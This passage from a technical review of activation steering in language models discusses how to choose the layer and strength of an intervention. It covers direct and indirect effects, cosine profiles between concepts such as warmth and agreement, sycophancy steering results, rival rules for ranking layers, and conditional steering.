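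Every answer in these tests is a single token, and the same token determines both A(l) and the steering effect. The results therefore don't show that A(l) would work for behaviours such as flattery, which a model can express in many different words. Billa tested only one broader behaviour, refusal in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and instead of A(l) measured how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. Across the eight layers tested, this probe-like measure had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. In layers 0 to 2, the direction separated 65 to 88 per cent of prompts correctly but steering failed, while from layer 8 to the last layer both worked well. For refusal, choosing a layer by how well the direction separated prompts would therefore have led to a good steering layer.

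### Direct and indirect effects

Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, separates the ways a steering vector can reach the output. Let W be the unembedding combined with the final normalisation, and let R be the matrix that gives what all later layers add in response to a small push v. The change in the logits is then approximately

W(v + Rv) = Wv + WRv

Wv is the direct effect, and WRv is the indirect effect through later layers. At the end of the last layer, R is zero, so only the direct effect remains.

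The logit lens measures only the direct effect. In the earlier example where later layers add twice the first number to the second, a push of (1, 0) has a direct effect of 0 on the token's score and an indirect effect of 2. This vector would therefore look useless under the logit lens.

Billa explains the success of A(l) by treating the rest of the network as roughly linear, so that adding a steering vector adds the vector's logit-lens scores to the output. This amounts to ignoring WRv, and it should be most accurate near the end of the network, where few layers are left to respond. In three models, the logit-lens score that a steering vector gives the target token correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84.

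To find out how much of a vector's effect is indirect, Gupta proposes removing its direct effect on a chosen list of words. For a deception vector, the list might include "lie", "trick" and "honest". Each word's score depends on one row of W, so the experimenter removes from the vector everything that lies in the space spanned by those rows. The remaining vector v′ has no direct effect on the listed words. The comparison is then

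ratio = change in behaviour with v′ / change in behaviour with v

A ratio near 0 would suggest that the vector mainly promotes those words, and a ratio near 1 would suggest that it works through later layers. The list of words has to be limited because the output vectors of Llama 2-7B's 32,000 tokens span the whole 4,096-dimensional activation space, so only a vector of zeros would have no direct effect on any token.

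Gupta's manuscript develops the mathematics but reports no experimental results, and the ratio would need careful interpretation. A low ratio would not prove that the original effect was direct, because removing part of the vector also removes that part's indirect effect. A high ratio could arise because v′ still directly promotes synonyms missing from the list.

An experiment with images isolates the indirect effect in another way. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter that lets GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter text model, process images. They showed it pictures of dogs and pushed the activations at the image tokens covering the dog towards "cat". The model answers at a later token, so the push can affect the answer only indirectly, through attention.

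The researchers compared several directions on 12 images at two layers each, giving 24 cases, with the strength always set to 20 per cent of the average activation length. Steering with the Jacobian-lens direction for "cat", which accounts for how later layers respond, raised the score for "cat" above the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of the 24 cases. The output vector for "cat", the difference in means between cat and dog images, and a random direction each changed the answer in at most one case. After steering with the Jacobian-lens direction, the model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so steering had not simply disrupted the model's representation of the image.

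The same method failed in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. These models named the animals correctly without steering, but no steering strength changed the answer in more than one of 12 cases. The Jacobian-lens directions also gave only a weak readout of the images in these models. Lee and colleagues caution that the comparison does not show that steering improves with scale, because the models also differ in family and training.

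### Why do the two studies favour different layers?

Wang and colleagues recommend steering at 50 to 75 per cent of depth, whereas Billa's measure, A(l), points to the last quarter. Different architectures probably don't explain the gap, because it also appears between two related models with 28 layers each. Steering works best at layers 18 to 20 in the language part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which derives from Qwen2.5, while A(l) peaks at layers 25 and 26 in Qwen2.5-7B.

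The results more likely differ because the experimenters were trying to change different things. Wang and colleagues wanted a joyful tone in responses of up to 80 tokens, which the model can produce with many different words and topics. Promoting the same few words at every token would do this badly, so later layers have to turn the vector's effect into joyful words that fit the sentence. Billa wanted one particular token, such as "Paris", to come next. Promoting that token directly is enough, and a vector can do so more reliably near the output, where the activations already favour specific answers.

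In Billa's demonstration with Gemma-2-2B, steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13 did not change the continuation. The middle layers may not yet contain the answer at the last token of the prompt. If so, the difference between London and Paris prompts there has little to do with either city's name.

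The rules for the strength of the push also favour different depths. Activations usually become longer from layer to layer, and a difference in means grows too as later layers add to it. In this invented example, the activation has a length of 50 at layer 10 and 200 at layer 24, and the difference in means has lengths of 5 and 100:

| Rule for the length of the push | Layer 10 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
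| 12% of the activation's length (Wang and colleagues) | 6 (12% of the activation) | 24 (12%) |
| Raw difference in means (Billa) | 5 (10%) | 100 (50%) |
| Fixed length of 15 (Shou and Guan, for Llama and Qwen) | 15 (30%) | 15 (7.5%) |

Steering with the raw difference in means favors late layers, because the push at layer 24 is five times as strong relative to the activation as the push at layer 10. Using a fixed length favors early layers, which might contribute to the erratic early effects in Shou and Guan's experiments. Scaling to the activation's length avoids both biases, but the same relative push can still disturb the text more at one layer than at another. It would be fairer to compare layers at strengths that cause equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for directions within one layer.

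The best steering layer also depends on how the experimenter finds the vector. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors improved mathematical reasoning even in the earliest layers. When a difference-in-means vector fails in those layers, the cause may be the vector rather than the layer. A direct test would steer both the tone of long responses and single factual answers, using the same model and matched strengths.

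### Do interventions at one layer fade?

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's ratings of a story change as the story progresses. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. They also trained probes to predict these ratings from the activation at the end of the sentence, without asking the question. The probes were close to their best at layer 9, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

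Adding the probe's own direction to the activations at a single layer did not change the model's ratings. To trace the effect, the researchers applied happiness probes from other layers to the steered activations. Steering at layer 8 raised the happiness score there, but the increase vanished within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the increase lasted until the output, and the ratings changed.

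The fading appears to be specific to the probe directions. Bigelow and colleagues report that adding the difference in means at a single layer did change the ratings. It affected other emotions less than the probe directions did, but its largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good probes often make weak steering vectors.

Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers correct for the intervention, which is known as self-repair. But the scores could also fall without any correction, because each layer has its own probe. If the added vector is (1, 0) and a later layer's probe is (0.1, 0.995), the vector's contribution to the score drops from 1 to 0.1 even though the vector is still in the stream. Steering at eight layers avoids this mismatch by using each layer's own probe direction. It also adds a vector eight times instead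 of once, so its success may be partly due to greater total strength.

Applying the layer 8 probe to the activations at later layers would help distinguish these explanations. If its score also fell back to normal, some later layer must have written something that cancelled the steering vector. If the score stayed high, the vector would still be present, and the ratings would have stayed the same because later layers did not use it.

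## How can a cosine profile help decide where to intervene?

A cosine profile can show, before any steering, at which layers a push towards one concept would also move the activation along another concept's direction. This helps shortlist layers when the side effect to avoid has its own direction. But the profile can't show which of those layers will change the model's behaviour, so the final choice still depends on steering tests.

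### A selection procedure

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to sound warmer but worries that it will also agree with more false claims. Warmth is the target concept and agreement is the unwanted one. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Write examples in which warmth and agreement vary independently, and set other prompts aside for testing.
2. Compute a difference in means for each concept at every layer, using the same token position for both.
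3. Check both directions with split halves of the data and shuffled labels, and drop layers where either direction is unreliable.
4. Plot the cosine between the two directions against layer, and shortlist layers where it is low. Keep one layer where it is high, to test whether the cosine predicts anything.
5. Steer at each shortlisted layer over a range of strengths. Measure warmth, agreement and the general quality of the text, and repeat with random directions of the same length.
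6. Choose the layer and strength on one set of held-out prompts, then measure the result on another.

The second set of prompts matters because the best of many settings usually owes part of its score to luck.

### An invented example

Suppose a model's directions for warmth and agreement have cosines of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10 at layers 6, 14 and 22. At each layer, let a and b be the warmth and agreement directions, scaled to length 1, and let c be their cosine. Pushing the activation 8 units towards warmth adds 8a to it, which changes the agreement score by 8a·b = 8c.

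The developer could also remove the overlap before steering. Subtracting cb from a leaves a vector perpendicular to b, with length

|a − cb| = √(1 − c²)

| Layer | Cosine | Change in agreement score from a push of 8a | Share of a's length left after removing the overlap | Push needed without the overlap to raise the warmth score by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 0.31 | 25.6 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 10.0 |
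| 22 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.995 | 8.0 |

At layer 6, the original push moves the activation almost as far towards agreement as towards warmth. Removing the overlap prevents this, but the push then has to be more than three times as long to have the same effect on the warmth score, and a push that long could degrade the text. The remaining vector may also be mostly noise. If two independent estimates of the same direction, from samples of this size, had a cosine of only 0.95, warmth and agreement could be the same direction.

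At layer 22, the overlap is so small that removing it has little effect. Based on the profile alone, the developer would choose this layer.

### What happens after the push

The table describes only the layer where the push enters, but later layers can change how much the push affects agreement. Suppose the layer after 22 responds to warmth by adding half as much along the agreement direction, which stays the same. The push then becomes 8a + 4b, and the change in the agreement score rises from 0.8 to 4.8, the same as for a push at layer 14. Later layers could also cancel the agreement part of a push at layer 14, which would make layer 14 a better place to intervene than its cosine suggests.

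The profile can't show these responses because it comes from an unsteered model. If the cosine rises again in deeper layers, as it did for the two kinds of agreement in Qwen3-30B, there is more reason to suspect that they occur. To check directly, the developer can steer at layer 22 and record the agreement score at every later layer, using each layer's own agreement direction. Even then, a change in the score may not affect what the model writes.

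### A case where overlap did not predict the effect

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that a steering vector can overlap equally with two kinds of agreement and still affect one much more than the other. Buchan tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on 25 topics, each with two opposing statements. For example, the user said in one prompt that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats, and asked each time whether the model agreed. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60 per cent of the time. Other topics had a factually correct side, such as that the Earth is round.

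The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before a disagreeing answer minus the average before an agreeing one. Adding twice this vector reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 per cent, but agreement with correct factual statements by only 14 per cent. Without steering, the model agreed at similar rates, 93 and 96 per cent respectively. When Buchan tested random directions on some of the items, the two reductions differed by 7 points instead of 75.

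Buchan then looked for a geometric explanation. Activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along mostly different dimensions. The smallest principal angle between their subspaces was 24 degrees, and most of the others were between 65 and 89 degrees. The steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so anyone judging by the projections would have expected similar effects on both kinds of agreement. A vector lying mainly in the sycophantic subspace would have explained the result.

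The lengths and spread of the activations were similar too, so Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, as the model generates its answer. A simpler possibility is that the model was more certain about the facts than about the opinions. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" were 3 for an opinion and 8 for a fact. The model would agree with both in nearly all of the 20 answers that Buchan sampled per item. After an intervention that lowered both log-odds by 5, it would agree with the opinion 12 per cent of the time and with the fact 95 per cent of the time. Measuring the logits of "yes" and "no" would test this explanation.

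Buchan's vector contrasts all disagreement with all agreement, so it isn't specific to sycophancy. A cosine profile between separate directions for the two kinds of agreement might predict side effects better. The result also comes from a single model with weights compressed to 4 bits. Still, it is a good reason to measure the unwanted behaviour itself instead of relying on the overlap.

The measured effect of steering also depends on the wording of the test prompts. Buchan originally prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Steering at half the strength used above lowered agreement with correct facts by only 3 per cent under that prompt, but by 30 per cent under a neutral prompt with the same question. Held-out prompts should therefore include several framings of the task.

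### Do a concept's own examples agree?

A low cosine with the unwanted concept is useful only at a layer where steering works, so the developer also needs a way to predict which layers those are. Billa's linear accessibility profile is one option for behaviours expressed in a single token.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, propose another. "Rank-1" means that the intervention uses a single direction. For each concept, they had a language model write five pairs of opposing instructions and combined each pair with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors at every layer. Their alignment score A is the average cosine over all pairs of these vectors:

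A = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i < j

A measures much the same thing as Braun and colleagues' agreement score, which is the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. If every difference has length 1, their score is about √A, so an A of 0.36 corresponds to a score of about 0.60.

A compares examples of one concept with one another, whereas the cosine in a profile compares the directions of two concepts. A could therefore be high for warmth at layer 6 of the imaginary model, even though the warmth direction there is nearly parallel to agreement. A good candidate layer would have a high A, which suggests that it has a consistent direction to steer with, and a low cosine with agreement, which suggests that this direction is distinct from the unwanted one.

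Robertson and colleagues tested A on 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The concepts included humour, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. They computed A at the last token of the prompt, but steered with the average difference over the response, because that vector worked better.

An automatic search then tried different layers and strengths, using the results so far to choose each new combination. In every trial, the steered model answered 100 held-out questions, and another language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The final score was the average of the two ratings.

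Searching all layers took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95 per cent of the best score in that run. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest A took 8.2 trials, about 40 per cent fewer, and changed the final best score by only 0.16 points on average. A trial on the Gemma models took about four and a half minutes, so the narrower search saved roughly 25 minutes of computing per concept.

The 15 layers included the best one in 45 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. In 8 combinations, restricting the choice to these layers noticeably lowered the final score, by 10.8 points in the worst case. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, for example, A was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25.

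Robertson and colleagues reduced these failures from 8 to 4 by adding to the shortlist the 15 layers where the differences agreed most during the response. The combined shortlist contained the best layer in 83 per cent of cases, but it typically had 20 to 25 layers, which is most of the 27 that the paper counts in its smallest model.

A fixed block of layers might work as well as A. The paper's best settings for Gemma 3 27B use a layer from 28 to 42 for 19 of the 20 concepts. Choosing the best block of 15 layers for each model would cover 53 of the 60 combinations, or 88 per cent. This comparison favours the blocks, because they are chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that much of A's success could come from pointing to the middle of the network. Testing A against a block chosen in advance would show how much it adds.

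For some concepts, changing the layer won't help much because the direction changes from question to question, and a single vector can only approximate those directions at any layer. Robertson and colleagues measured this variation by dividing how well the differences agreed within one question by how well they agreed overall. Where this ratio was higher, the best score from steering tended to be lower (a correlation of −0.46).

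### Rival rules for ranking layers

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to choose a layer without steering first. One rule picks the layer where the two groups of activations are most separable along the steering direction. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, adds the average cosine between each example's activation difference and the steering vector to this measure of separability.

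At each layer, TopoSteer rescales the activations so that every coordinate varies equally, then connects all the difference vectors with the shortest network of straight lines. It picks the layer where this network is longest, which favours layers where the differences vary most. A second version first scales each difference to length 1, so that only the directions count.

The table shows the probability (%) of the answer that displays the target trait, averaged over six sets of personality questions. Each method chose one layer.

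| Model | No steering | Random layer | Most separable | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

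Steering at the most separable layer did worse than steering at a randomly chosen layer in three of the five models, and worse than no steering in the smallest Qwen model. This fits the evidence that a layer where a concept is easy to read can be a poor place to change it.

The results also conflict with the advice to choose layers where the differences agree. The directions-only version of TopoSteer prefers layers where the differences point in more varied directions, roughly the opposite of a high A. Yet it beat LayerNavigator by 7.5 points in Qwen2.5 3B, and the two were within 1.5 points of each other in the other models. The two studies used different tasks, and Nguyen and colleagues kept the strength fixed. Until someone compares the rules on the same tasks with tuned strengths, none is reliable enough to replace a sweep.

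### Where a prompt has its effect

If an instruction in the prompt can produce the behaviour, the developer can look at where in the network the instruction acts. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) told three models to be evil, to be sycophantic or to make things up. They then ran each response through the model twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The length of the difference at each layer shows how far the instruction has shifted the response's activations by that layer.

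They also isolated each layer's own contribution. They ran the layer on activations that the instruction had already shifted, but replaced the activations of the instruction itself with ordinary ones. The change in the layer's output shows how much the layer was still drawing from the instruction.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and trait, the layer chosen for steering was the last one with a large contribution of its own, or the layer just after it. The total shift begins to level off at about the same depth. This makes sense because steering at that depth can replace most of the instruction's effect, while steering much earlier would miss the contributions of the layers in between.

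The nine cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Earlier work had found the most effective steering layers for two of the models, but Heyman and Vandeputte chose layer 16 themselves for the third, Llama 3.2 3B. The pattern was also nearly the same for all three traits within each model, so the nine cases are closer to three independent ones. The chosen layer was 16 in seven cases and 20 in the other two.

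The same paper shows how the effect of a steering vector changes in the layers after it is added. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a constant vector at one layer at first left the activations further from those produced by the instruction than they were without steering. A few layers later, they were closer than without steering. The instruction affects some tokens strongly and others barely, and the later layers appear to redistribute the vector's effect across tokens in a similar way.

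### Sweeping layer and strength

The strength of each push should again be set relative to the activation's length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that this length also varies between prompts at the same layer, much more in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen models. It therefore helps to record both how far the activation turns and how much longer it becomes.

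Turning an activation by a large angle can damage the model's text even if the activation keeps its original length. When Aparin and Gaintseva let the length grow by up to 20 per cent, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, fell by a factor of up to 1.8, and the effect on the target behaviour hardly changed. They also tested general ability with 300 multiple-choice questions. A developer could use either perplexity or multiple-choice questions to measure side effects for which no direction is known.

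Steering in both directions gives another check. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) chooses the layer where adding and subtracting the vector have the most balanced effects. If adding and subtracting a warmth vector both make the model warmer, the vector probably isn't controlling warmth. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the logit gap between two answers at different steering strengths. The slope measures how much the behaviour changes per unit of strength, although it can hide a sudden breakdown at high strengths.

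Layers are easiest to compare when the steering strength at each is set to produce the same change in the target. In the invented example, suppose the developer needs the warmth rating to rise by 15 points. Steering at layer 14 achieves this but also raises agreement with false claims by 2 points. At layer 22, warmth rises by only 5 points before the text becomes repetitive. Layer 14 is then the better choice, even though the cosine between the warmth and agreement directions is six times as high there as at layer 22.

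### One layer, several layers, or a probe elsewhere

A single layer is a sensible starting point because it has fewer settings to tune and makes the intervention's effects easier to trace. Several layers are worth trying if the effect fades before the output, or if the strength needed at one layer degrades the generated text.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors to reproduce the effect of an instruction, then compared steering at one layer with steering at every layer, using strengths that gave a coherence rating of 80 out of 100. Steering at one layer gave average trait scores of 72 to 89 in the three models, and steering at every layer gave 96 to 99. However, they trained the vectors for all layers together, so training could adjust each vector to the effects of the others. Differences in means computed separately at each layer lack this adjustment.

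Steering more layers can also lower the score. When Nguyen and colleagues used LayerNavigator on Llama 3B, the average score rose from 73.8 with one layer to 81.4 with two, then fell to 75.1 with three. They kept the strength per layer the same, so adding the third layer also increased the total steering strength. Measurements from the unsteered model may no longer apply after steering the first layer, so they also tried recomputing the vectors and the ranking before adding each further layer, but this made no consistent difference.

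A developer who intervenes at several layers has to consider the overlap at each one. In the invented example, splitting the push of 8 equally between layers 14 and 22 would change the agreement score by 2.4 at layer 14 and 0.4 at layer 22. The total of 2.8 is more than three times the change from applying the whole push at layer 22, even before counting any effects in later layers.

It makes sense to probe at one layer and intervene at another when the model should change its behaviour only in some situations. For example, a probe might detect a harmful request and switch on a refusal vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes conditional activation steering, which adds the steering vector only if the activation's cosine with a separate "condition" vector exceeds a threshold. The developer can then choose the probe and its layer for accuracy, and the steering vector and its layer for their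 effect on behaviour.

Detecting a concept and steering it don't always need different directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a logistic regression boundary to decide when to intervene. It reports that the average cosine between the classifier's direction and the difference in means was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen.

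The order of the probe and intervention layers also matters. If the probe is at layer 20 and the intervention at layer 14, the current token has already passed layer 14 by the time the probe gives its result. Steering can then begin only at the next token, unless the system runs the current one again. Placing the probe before the intervention avoids this delay. It also prevents the steering vector from directly changing the probe's result at the same token, although attention can still carry the effects of steering forward from earlier tokens.
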